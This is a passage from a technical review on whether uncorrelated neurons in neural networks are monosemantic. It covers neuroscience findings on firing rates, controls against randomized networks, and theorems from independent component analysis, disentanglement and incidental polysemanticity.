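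A model in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* also predicts that a threshold causes most of the reduction in correlation, but places it one step earlier, where bipolar cells pass their signals to ganglion cells. Some cell types don't fit this account. According to *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, some ganglion cells are highly correlated when the stimulus includes the sudden shifts that eye movements cause. Nonlinear processing inside the receptive field produces these correlations, so in the retina too, a nonlinearity can create correlation as well as remove it. This processing even makes some light-preferring and dark-preferring cells fire together.

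*Correlation between neural spike trains increases with firing rate* (de la Rocha, Doiron and colleagues, 2007) reports the clearest test of firing rate. Pairs of unconnected cortical neurons in a dish received correlated inputs, and the correlation between their spikes rose with their firing rate even when the correlation between their inputs stayed the same. The same relationship held in a threshold-linear model, which is essentially a ReLU. *Universal properties of correlation transfer in integrate-and-fire neurons* (Shea-Brown, Josić and colleagues, 2007) derives it mathematically for a standard model of spiking neurons.

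The relationship between correlation and firing rate can reverse when neurons act on one another. In the simulations in *Investigating the Correlation–Firing Rate Relationship in Heterogeneous Recurrent Networks*, correlations often fell as firing rates rose, partly because those models treat synaptic input differently. The neurons in a standard hidden layer do not feed into one another, so they are more like the unconnected pairs in the dish.

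Recordings from living animals are consistent with the results from the dish. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015), in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, analysed 22,705 pairs of neurons in seven anaesthetised cats. They measured "noise correlation", the correlation that remains after subtracting each neuron's average response to the stimulus. It averaged 0.03 and rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the pair's firing rate (the geometric mean of the two neurons' rates). They also calculated the limits that on/off firing imposes on correlation and found that the measured values were much closer to zero than those limits. The limits therefore do not explain the trend, though a threshold acting on shared input could. The dependence on firing rate is still relevant to an artificial network that always gives the same activation for the same input, but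 such a network has no noise correlation to compare with the value of 0.03.

Measured correlations also depend heavily on method. Earlier estimates of the average noise correlation in this part of the cortex ranged from about 0.001 to 0.35. In *Measuring and interpreting neuronal correlations*, Cohen and Kohn (2011) used simulations to look for reasons for such disagreements. They found that response strength, the time window for counting spikes, the rules for assigning spikes to neurons and the animal's internal state can each bias the result. Schulz and colleagues tested spike assignment directly by replacing some of each neuron's spikes with unsorted background spikes while keeping its firing rate constant. Correlations rose by a factor of up to 1.75.

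A language model's activations need no sorting, but the analyst still makes a choice similar to that of the time window, between correlating single tokens and correlating averages over passages. Suppose two neurons share a weak signal about a document's topic that makes up 2% of each neuron's variance, and the rest is independent from token to token. The neurons correlate at 0.02 over single tokens. Averaging each neuron's activation over 100 tokens of a document cancels most of the independent part and raises the correlation to 0.67. Averaging over passages is therefore an easy way to look for shared features that persist through a text.

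### Controls for firing rate

The most direct control is to compare the target neuron with others in the layer that fire about as often. An analyst can take the 200 neurons with the closest firing rates, find each one's largest correlation with the rest of the layer, and see where the target ranks. If half of them have a largest correlation as small as the target's, the target is ordinary for a neuron that fires so rarely. It helps to match on μ/σ as well, since that ratio sets the lower limit on correlation for graded activations. Schulz and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs by first dividing each correlation by the average for pairs with the same firing rate.

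The shifting procedure from the previous section also controls for firing rate, because it leaves the target's rate unchanged. If the real correlations are no larger than the shifted ones, either the neuron has no partner or the analysis could not have detected one from this data. To help decide between these, the analyst can add an artificial partner to the layer, one that is on whenever the target is on and for a random 10% of other inputs, and repeat the analysis. If the method misses the artificial partner, its failure to find a real one is not evidence that none exists.

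Another option is to divide each correlation by the largest value the two neurons could have reached. The formulas above give the limits for on/off neurons. For graded activations, sorting both lists in the same order and correlating them gives the upper limit, and sorting them in opposite orders gives the lower one. After rescaling, the on/off Lisbon and place-name neurons score 1, and two neurons that never fire together score −1. But rescaling also magnifies noise by the same factor. With rates of 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, chance alone leaves about 37% of independent pairs never firing together, and all of them score −1.

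Conditional firing probabilities are easier to interpret. The place-name neuron fires on 10% of all inputs but on 100% of the inputs that activate the Lisbon neuron. For two on/off neurons with a bias of −2 and an input correlation of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.16, but the second neuron fires on 18% of the inputs that activate the first, compared with 2.3% overall. Both directions need checking, because the Lisbon neuron fires on only 1% of the inputs that activate the place-name neuron, although this is ten times its overall rate of 0.1%.

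The counts behind these probabilities also show how strong the evidence is. In a sample where the Lisbon neuron fires ten times, the place-name neuron is on all ten times. If the two were independent, this would happen in one in ten billion such samples. Another neuron with a rate of 0.001 might share one of the ten firings, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Both correlations are about 0.1, but only the first is evidence of a relationship.

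Unlike a ReLU neuron's activation, a SwiGLU neuron's is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff for "on", preferably one each for positive and negative values. The analyst should also check that the conclusion holds with different cutoffs.

### The same measurement on an untrained network

Training may explain little of why a neuron has weaker correlations than its matched neighbours, because random weights already produce weak correlations in a wide layer. When a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two neurons before the nonlinearity equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The typical cosine is about 0.016 with 4,096 inputs, by the same calculation as for 768 inputs in the previous section.

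For one neuron among 10,000, the largest cosine is about 4.3/√4,096, or 0.067, and a ReLU with zero bias reduces the resulting correlation to about 0.05. If every neuron has a bias of −2, so that it fires 2.3% of the time, the largest correlation is only about 0.007. These neurons are uncorrelated by any ordinary standard, but none is dedicated to a single feature, because each has a nonzero weight on every input and so mixes all the features that the inputs carry.

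Real inputs to a layer are correlated, which raises these figures. If S is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the typical correlation before the nonlinearity is 1/√D, where D = (tr S)²/tr(S²) is the effective number of dimensions and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When D is 100, the typical correlation is 0.1, even in a layer with thousands of inputs. Running the untrained network on the same text is therefore better than relying on the formula.

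*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond. For a neural network, the proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B copies with randomized weights. If k of them give a result at least as extreme as the real network's, the p-value is

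(1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The result being tested is the target neuron's largest correlation, and smaller values count as more extreme. An analyst who searched the layer for its least correlated neuron has to run the same search on every randomized copy.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained simple classifiers to detect, from the activations of the language model BERT, whether a film review is positive. Classifiers on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. In a test on places' coordinates, the word embeddings of Pythia-160m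 accounted for about 45% of the variance, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through randomized layers. The trained network did better than that by its final layers, so comparing against randomized networks does not reject every result.

One control keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers above them, which shows how much of the result comes from the words alone. Another randomly rotates the layer's activations, which keeps everything the layer represents but replaces its neurons with arbitrary directions. If those directions are as weakly correlated as the neurons, low correlation is not a special property of the neurons.

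A randomized network should also match the trained one's firing rates. At initialization, biases are often zero and ReLU neurons fire on about half of all inputs. Next to these, a trained neuron that fires on 2% of inputs would look unusually uncorrelated only because it fires less. Adjusting each random neuron's bias until it fires as often as its trained counterpart removes this difference.

Clear descriptions can also arise without training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a larger set of rarely active units. Another language model described 100 units per autoencoder, then used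 each description to judge which marked tokens activated the unit. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. They did no better than chance for a control in which each word received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each autoencoder unit's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, whereas units in the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a handful. Units tied to different tokens never fire together, so by the formula at the start of this section their correlations are close to zero. Rare firing, near-zero correlation and an easy description can therefore all arise because each position in a text holds one token. The same measurement works for hidden neurons. If nearly all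 of a neuron's activation falls on one token, the feature it carries may be only that token's identity, which was already present in the embedding.

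## The conditions under which zero correlation means no shared features

A neuron may share features with other neurons in its layer even if its correlations with them are near zero and neither sampling noise nor rare firing explains this. A shared feature can raise or lower the covariance of two neurons, so the effects of several shared features can cancel. Zero covariance rules out shared features only if something prevents this cancellation.

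### The published argument

Yan and colleagues argue that uncorrelated neurons are monosemantic, as part of a case for training language models to have less correlated activations. They start from a measure of superposition that Elhage and colleagues used, the sum of the squared inner products between different columns of W. The sum is zero when WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. They then take a linear layer Z = WX, assume that XᵀX = I, and write

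ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D

On this basis they use the correlation between activations as a proxy for monosemanticity.

The last step of the algebra does not hold in general. Replacing WᵀW with D gives XᵀDX, which equals D only in special cases, such as when D is a multiple of the identity. If D has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and X is a 45° rotation, XᵀDX has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it.

ZᵀZ also compares inputs, not neurons, because each column of X is one input. Covariances between neurons come from ZZᵀ. If the features are independent and have unit variance, the neurons' covariance matrix is WWᵀ. Its entries are dot products between rows of W, whereas superposition depends on the columns.

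Even if the algebra were correct, the conclusion would not follow, because the 45° rotation from the first section keeps the columns orthogonal and still mixes two features in every neuron. The derivation also starts from monosemantic neurons and concludes that their activations are uncorrelated. Using zero correlation as a proxy for monosemanticity requires the converse, that neurons with uncorrelated activations are monosemantic.

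Yan and colleagues added a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The penalty, weighted by 0.0001, is ‖zzᵀ − I‖², the squared distance between the activations' correlation matrix and the identity matrix. On a toxicity dataset, the share of answers that GPT-3.5 accepted rose from 44% to 56% for Llama 2 7B and from 30% to 43% for the chat version. For Llama 3 8B, it rose only from 56% to 57%, and with an ordinary sparsity penalty it was 58%.

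The penalty may therefore be useful in training, but the evidence that it makes neurons monosemantic is weak. The decorrelation score compares inputs (see the section on measurement). A second proxy, based on biases and weight norms, can be applied to GPT-2 but not to Llama, which has no biases, so the two proxies were never compared on the same model. Yan and colleagues also list the words that prominent units promote. In layer 32 of the model trained on the toxicity data, these include "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". But the list covers only models trained with the penalty, so it can't show what the penalty changed.

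### Uncorrelated neurons that share features

For two linear neurons and independent features, the covariance is

Cov(h₁, h₂) = Σⱼ w₁ⱼ w₂ⱼ Var(fⱼ)

where w₁ⱼ is neuron 1's weight on feature j. Only shared features contribute. A contribution is positive if the two weights have the same sign and negative if they differ.

The smallest example of cancellation has two features with equal variance:

h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

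Feature 1 adds half its variance to the covariance and feature 2 subtracts the same amount, so the neurons are exactly uncorrelated even though each one carries both features. The same can happen when the features have unequal variances. For example, if feature 1 has four times the variance of feature 2, then the neurons f₁ + 2f₂ and f₁ − 2f₂ are uncorrelated.

Cancellation also occurs when features outnumber neurons. Suppose five features with equal variance point to the corners of a regular pentagon in the plane of two linear neurons.

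| Feature | Direction | Weight in neuron 1 | Weight in neuron 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.29 |

The products add up to zero, so the two neurons are exactly uncorrelated, even though they share four features and neuron 1 also carries the fifth.

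The pentagon is an example of what Ivanitskiy and colleagues and other mathematicians call a tight frame, a set of columns for which WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. For n features with unit-length columns in m neurons, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap between columns:

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n(n − m)/m, summing over all i ≠ j

For the pentagon, the limit is 7.5. Only tight frames reach the limit, so if the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear layer that packs them with the least possible total overlap has exactly uncorrelated neurons. In such a layer, zero correlation is a sign of efficient superposition. Trained networks can come close to this arrangement. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say that the weights in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues sometimes resemble an especially regular kind of tight frame.

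Networks can also learn to mix features when they have enough dimensions to represent them separately. One small network trained on modular addition represented each number with waves of two frequencies. Its embedding had four columns, enough to give each frequency its own pair, but every column mixed both. Multiplying the embedding by a suitable matrix separated the frequencies, and applying the same matrix to the next layer's weights left the output unchanged. In hand-built solutions to the same task, mixing lowered the training loss, apparently because it lets weights of limited size produce larger outputs.

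Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so they provide an early empirical test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) scored directions in a small language model by how well a written description predicted their activations. Sparse autoencoder units scored well above principal components in the early layers but had little advantage by the last layer. Being uncorrelated was evidently not enough to make a direction easy to describe.

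### When the contributions cannot cancel

If no weight is negative, every feature that two linear neurons share adds a positive term to their covariance, so zero covariance means that they share no features. This also holds for nonlinear neurons if the features are independent and no neuron's activation ever falls when a feature rises. A ReLU neuron with non-negative weights meets the second condition whatever its bias.

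To prove this, take a feature f that affects both neurons. Let a(f) and b(f) be the average activations of neurons 1 and 2 at a given value of f. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov(h₁, h₂) = E[Cov(h₁, h₂ | f)] + Cov(a(f), b(f))

The second part is positive. If f′ is another independent draw of the same feature, then

Cov(a(f), b(f)) = ½ E[(a(f) − a(f′))(b(f) − b(f′))]

Neither a nor b ever decreases as the feature f increases, so the differences in a and b between two draws of f never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Because f affects both neurons, a and b each increase somewhere in its range. Both differences are therefore nonzero when one draw is low enough and the other is high enough, so the average product is positive.

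The first part is the covariance that remains when f is fixed. Both activations are still non-decreasing functions of the other features, so we can split off those features one at a time in the same way. Each split adds a term that is zero or positive, so the first part cannot be negative. This result is known as Harris's inequality. The total covariance is positive whenever the neurons share a feature, so zero covariance means they share none.

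A feature may also lower activations, as long as it doesn't raise one neuron's activation and lower the other's. Reversing the sign of a feature that only lowers activations gives the previous case.

With linear neurons, a small correlation also limits how much two neurons can share. A feature that accounts for a fraction s₁ of neuron 1's variance and s₂ of neuron 2's adds √(s₁s₂) to their correlation, and no other feature can offset this. If the correlation is below 0.04 and neuron 2 carries only one feature, that feature accounts for less than 0.16% of neuron 1's variance. At the same correlation, a feature equally important to both neurons accounts for less than 4% of each neuron's variance.

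Real features are often not independent, and two neurons that both respond positively to the same feature can then be uncorrelated. Suppose neuron 1 detects a feature present in 1% of inputs, and neuron 2 fires with strength 1 on a different 30% of inputs. Their covariance is slightly negative because they never fire together. Now let neuron 2 also respond to neuron 1's feature, with a strength of about 0.3. Its average activation is then the same whether that feature is present or absent, so the covariance is zero. If features instead tend to occur together, linear neurons with non-negative weights that share a feature still correlate, because the dependence only adds positive terms to the covariance. But neurons that share no features can then correlate too.

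Even where the result holds, each neuron's set may contain several features. Each set contains exactly one feature if the layer has as many neurons as features, all the neurons are uncorrelated with one another, and no information is lost. If a linear layer loses no information, W is invertible, so every neuron must carry at least one feature. No two neurons share a feature, so with n features and n neurons, each neuron must carry exactly one. This argument does not apply to a layer in superposition, which has more features than neurons.

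### How ReLU and sparsity help

Trained neurons usually have negative weights as well as positive ones, so their activations can fall when a feature rises. ReLU still limits cancellation, because its output is never negative. Suppose the features are so rare that the two neurons almost never have more than one active feature between them. Their covariance is then approximately

Cov(h₁, h₂) ≈ Σⱼ pⱼ E[h₁h₂ | only feature j is active]

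where pⱼ is the feature's firing rate. The full covariance also subtracts the product of the two means, but that product is proportional to the square of the firing rates and becomes negligible. None of the remaining terms is negative, so the covariance is close to zero only if almost no feature activates both neurons by itself.

In the pentagon layer, with a ReLU and no biases, the neurons' response profiles (their activations to each feature presented alone) are

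(1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) and (0, 0.95, 0.59, 0, 0)

Only feature 2 activates both neurons. If the features are equally rare and vary in the same way, the correlation is the cosine between the two neurons' profiles, about 0.24. Rotating the pentagon gives values between 0.24 and 0.39, so no rotation brings the correlation to zero. The correlation falls as the features become more common. With on/off features, it is 0.13 at a firing rate of 0.1 and −0.03 at a rate of 0.5.

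This approximation does not detect suppression. If neuron 1 computes ReLU(f₁) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(f₂ − f₁), feature 1 influences both neurons but never activates the second. With on/off features, the two neurons never fire together, which is hard to detect when firing is rare, as the previous section explained.

A more serious problem is that a layer can have many active features at once even if each one is rare. Suppose two ReLU neurons have no biases and random, normally distributed weights on the same 100,000 features. If at most one feature were active at a time, and most inputs had none, the neurons' activations would have a correlation of about 1/π, or 0.32. But if each feature is active independently on 0.1% of inputs, about 100 are active at a time. Each neuron's weighted sum is then close to normally distributed, and the two sums typically have a correlation of about 0.003.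 The activations are nearly uncorrelated too, although the neurons share all 100,000 features. So the number of a neuron's features that are active together matters more than how rare each feature is.

For gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, the argument applies to the positive and negative parts separately.

### Why independence is stronger evidence

The problem of recovering features from mixtures has a long history under the name of independent component analysis, or ICA. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, sets out the linear model

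X = AZ + μ

where we observe X and want to infer the independent sources Z and the mixing matrix A. In a linear layer, the neurons' activations are X, the features are Z, and A is the weight matrix W.

Covariances do not determine the weights. With n neurons and n features, W has n² entries, but the covariance matrix has only n(n + 1)/2 distinct ones. If we fix each feature's variance at 1, the remaining n(n − 1)/2 unknowns are the angles of a rotation. For 1,000 neurons, that leaves 499,500 unknown angles.

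If the features follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, no amount of data can determine these angles, because rotating independent Gaussian features of equal variance produces another set of independent Gaussian features. For other distributions, the angles can be determined from the full distribution of the activations. Forré proves that when there are as many neurons as features and no noise, non-Gaussian sources can be recovered up to their order, scale, sign and offset. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, so they meet the non-Gaussian condition.

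By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as given in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable they share is Gaussian. So if two linear neurons carry independent, non-Gaussian features and are themselves independent, they share no features, whatever the signs of their weights. Zero correlation is not enough, because with on/off features, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ are uncorrelated, but the second is nonzero exactly when the first equals 1.

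Correlating the squares of the activations can reveal this dependence. For uncorrelated linear neurons with independent features, after subtracting each neuron's mean,

Cov(h₁², h₂²) = Σⱼ w₁ⱼ² w₂ⱼ² κ₄(fⱼ)

Here κ₄ is the fourth cumulant of the feature, E[(f − μ)⁴] − 3 Var(f)². It is zero for a Gaussian feature and positive for an on/off feature with a firing rate below about 21%. Because the weights are squared, the contributions of sparse features cannot cancel. At a firing rate of 10%, the correlation between the squares is 0.56 for the pair f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, and 0.14 for the two linear pentagon neurons.

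This test also fails when neurons carry many features, because a sum of many independent variables is close to Gaussian. If two uncorrelated neurons share 10,000 features, each with a firing rate of 0.01 and weights of equal size, the neurons' squares correlate at only about 0.005.

When fewer features are active at once, a plot may be enough. If we plot the two linear pentagon neurons against each other, inputs with one active feature fall on five spokes, one in the direction of each feature. The spoke for feature 1 lies on neuron 1's axis, but the other four lie on neither axis, which shows that the neurons are mixed. Forré's results cover this case too, because the directions of independent, non-Gaussian sources are determined even when the sources outnumber the observed variables, as long as no two sources point along the same line.

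### Non-negative features

We can also find the missing rotation by using the fact that some features are never negative. Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017), in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*, review a theorem by Plumbley about independent, non-negative sources that sometimes come arbitrarily close to zero. If an orthonormal transformation of these sources (a rotation, possibly with reflections) never produces a negative output, it can only have reordered them.

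The proof is similar to the earlier one. If an output had a negative weight on some source, it would be negative when that source was present and the others were near zero. So if no output is ever negative, all the weights must be zero or positive. Two orthogonal rows of non-negative weights cannot both have a positive weight on the same source, so with equal numbers of sources and outputs, each output depends on exactly one source.

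The theorem requires linear outputs that are never negative. A ReLU layer's non-negative activations don't establish this, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Adding a bias can also make outputs non-negative without separating the features. For features between 0 and 1, (f₁ − f₂)/√2 + 1 is never negative, but it still mixes both features.

The theorem requires independent sources. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2020) restates it for sources that are only uncorrelated, but a small example shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose two features are both 0 on one input in nine, and on the rest one is 1 and the other is 2, with either order equally likely. They have equal variances and zero correlation, and each is sometimes exactly zero. Rotating them by 20° produces two outputs that are also uncorrelated and never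 negative, but each output mixes both features.

### Nonlinear mixing

If features can mix nonlinearly, even statistically independent neurons may share features. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that data alone cannot identify the original features without further assumptions. ("Disentangled" means roughly that each unit follows one underlying factor.) Any set of independent features with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every output depend on every feature. The outputs have exactly the same joint distribution as the original features, so they are still independent.

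For example, take two independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1. Convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert the results back. The outputs are again independent and uniform, so every measure of dependence between them is zero, but each output depends on both features.

The theorem allows mixing functions far more flexible than one matrix followed by a ReLU. It also requires a probability density, which excludes features that are exactly zero on most inputs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure the theorem does not account for, and that this structure could lead some models to find the right features anyway.

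Locatello and colleagues also tested the question by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They used six training methods and seven datasets whose underlying factors, such as an object's shape and position, were known. One method, DIP-VAE-I, directly penalizes covariance between the units, and its units had consistently low correlation. But across the experiment, the random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. There was no reliable way to pick out well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors, and low correlation between units could not replace those labels.

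### When training gives each neuron one feature

The way a network was trained might give a reason to expect each neuron to carry only one feature, even if zero correlation can't show it. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) study linear neurons that must have non-negative activations and use as little energy as possible, where energy is the average squared activation. They prove that if the features are independent and range from −a to a, and the total variance of the neurons is fixed, then each neuron carries at most one feature in every minimum-energy solution.

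Mixing features increases energy use because it requires a larger bias. A neuron that carries one feature with weight 1 needs a bias of a to stay non-negative. A neuron that computes 0.8f₁ − 0.6f₂ has the same variance, but it needs a bias of 1.4a because feature 1 can be at its minimum when feature 2 is at its maximum. The energy due to the bias rises from a² to 1.96a².

This result implies that a neuron carries no second feature, which is the half of "dedicated" that correlation hardly tests. Several neurons may still carry the same feature. In their related theorem, where the network must also reconstruct its input, replacing one neuron with four perfectly correlated copies, each at half the activity, uses exactly the same energy.

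A later correction to that second theorem adds the assumption that the neurons are linear, and the counterexample uses ReLUs. Two features, uniform between −1 and 1, feed four neurons that compute the ReLU of (f₁ + f₂)/√2, of (f₁ − f₂)/√2, and of the negatives of both. Every neuron mixes both features, yet the layer reconstructs its input perfectly with half the energy of the best linear solution. Four ReLU neurons that each respond to one sign of one feature use the same energy, so minimizing energy does not favor either layer. Correlation does distinguish the two layers here, because the ReLUs of (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 correlate at about −0.13, while the ReLUs of f₁ and f₂ are independent.

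Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, work out exactly when the minimum-energy linear solution gives every neuron one feature. They drop the assumption that the features are independent and find that what matters most is whether features can reach their extreme values together. For two uncorrelated features centred on zero, a mixed neuron uses less energy than two separate ones if

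b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is the bias that the mixed neuron needs and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of the separate ones. Suppose both features range from −1 to 1 and have equal weights. If both can equal −1 on the same input, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, and since 4 is greater than 2, separate neurons are cheaper. If their sum never falls below −1.3, the mixed neuron's squared bias is only 1.69, and mixing is cheaper. Trimming all four corners of the features' joint range equally would produce this change without making the features correlated.

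In one demonstration, removing a single data point switched the optimal solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in a nonlinear (ReLU) network trained to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing combinations of extreme values made neurons mix the two variables much more than adding an equally strong statistical dependence that kept those combinations. When two variables are correlated but still reach their extremes together, each can have its own neurons, and neurons that carry different variables will then be correlated.

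One of Dorrell and colleagues' sufficient conditions is that each feature can be at its minimum when any other feature is at its minimum or maximum. Sparse features, which are usually zero and sometimes appear alone, meet this condition even if they exclude one another. But the theorem also assumes that the layer has more neurons than features and that training penalizes both activity and weights. Whittington and colleagues note that penalties on activity are less common in machine learning than penalties on weights. In the pixel task, the variables did not separate without the constraints. A language model layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so the theorem gives no reason to expect each of its neurons to carry a single feature.

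## Uncorrelated neurons that carry several features, and dedicated neurons that are correlated

A neuron that shares no features with the rest of its layer may still carry several features. Small networks can learn such neurons even with many more neurons than features. They can also learn neurons that each carry a single feature but are strongly correlated with one another.

### How features land on the same neuron by chance

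The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the layer has too few neurons for its features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, which they call incidental polysemanticity. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same research, describes the model and the argument.

The model passes n features through m neurons, where m is at least n, and reconstructs them:

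h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh)

The hidden neurons are linear and have no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. If wᵢ is feature i's column of W, the training loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wₖᵢ|]

The first term is zero when the column has length 1, in which case the feature is output at full strength. The second is positive when two columns have a positive inner product, because each feature then also activates the other's output. The last term is a sparsity penalty on the activations, with strength λ. Without it, rotating the activations would leave the loss unchanged, and the neurons would be arbitrary directions.

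Training starts from small random weights, so each feature is initially spread over all m neurons. If we ignore the second term and some constants, the size of each weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wₖᵢ| − λ

The growth is proportional to the weight, but the penalty is the same for every weight. A weight therefore grows if it is larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) and otherwise shrinks to zero. For example, if λ is 0.01 and the column's squared length is 0.9, this threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the column becomes sparser, its length gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates more weights. The number of nonzero weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, until only one is left, most likely the one that was largest at the start.

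Two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the second term of the loss pushes both down until at least one of the features loses its place on that neuron. If they have opposite signs, the inner product is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing separates the features. Each pair of features therefore ends up sharing a neuron with probability 1/(2m). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

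n²/4m

In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Features are unlikely to share a neuron only when the number of neurons exceeds roughly the square of the number of features.

The argument's analysis of how each column becomes sparse is rigorous only when features do not interfere, and its treatment of collisions is informal. The training data also matters, because two features that never occur together can share a neuron without interfering. If both were present, their contributions to the neuron would cancel and the network would lose both. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together.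 The reply was that most unrelated features co-occur only very rarely in practice, but neither side had tested this.

Few large networks are trained with this kind of sparsity penalty, but other conditions, such as noise, can have a similar effect. Lecomte and colleagues also find incidental polysemanticity when they add noise to the neurons. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023) reports that random noise in the training data makes activations sparse without any penalty on them.

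### One feature on each sign

Each shared neuron in this model has a weight near 1 on one feature and near −1 on another. Its average activation over the training data is zero, and it is never active at the same time as another neuron, so its correlation with every other neuron is exactly zero. Two dedicated neurons are never active together either, but their averages are not zero, so with 256 features their correlation is about 0.004 in magnitude. Ranking the neurons in this layer from least to most correlated would therefore put the polysemantic ones first.

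A gated neuron can hold two features in this way, one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative, but a ReLU neuron can't. The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds positively to "it" and negatively to Russian words may be an example. Cammarata's estimate treats the positive and negative sides of such a neuron as two single-purpose poles, even though the neuron as a whole is not dedicated to one feature.

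### The odds under random assignment

ReLU neurons can also hold several features that all activate them. To see how often this would happen by chance, suppose we assign each of n features to one of m neurons at random. For large layers, the number of features on a neuron follows a Poisson distribution with mean c = n/m. A fraction e⁻ᶜ of neurons get no feature, and a fraction ce⁻ᶜ get exactly one.

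| Neurons per feature | No feature | One feature | Two or more | Polysemantic share of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |

No two neurons in any of these layers share a feature, so if the features are independent, the neurons are too, and every correlation is zero. When there are as many neurons as features, concluding from zero correlations that a neuron in use carries only one feature is wrong 42% of the time. Assuming the same thing without looking at the correlations would be wrong just as often, because the correlations are the same for every neuron.

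The model of Lecomte and colleagues has somewhat fewer polysemantic neurons than random assignment would produce, because training separates features that share a neuron with the same sign. If every feature survives, the formula n²/4m implies that about 33% of the neurons in use are polysemantic when m = n, and about 2.6% when m = 10n.

### When a feature gets a dimension to itself

When neurons are scarce, it can be worthwhile for features to share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work out which features do so. They define the capacity of feature i as

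Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if the feature's column is orthogonal to every other column, and it falls as the overlap grows. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the number of neurons. If one neuron carries k features with equal weights and no other neuron carries any of them, each of those features has a capacity of 1/k.

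At the lowest possible loss, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity between those features would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this shared amount until the feature's capacity reaches 1, and none if extra capacity would always reduce it by less.

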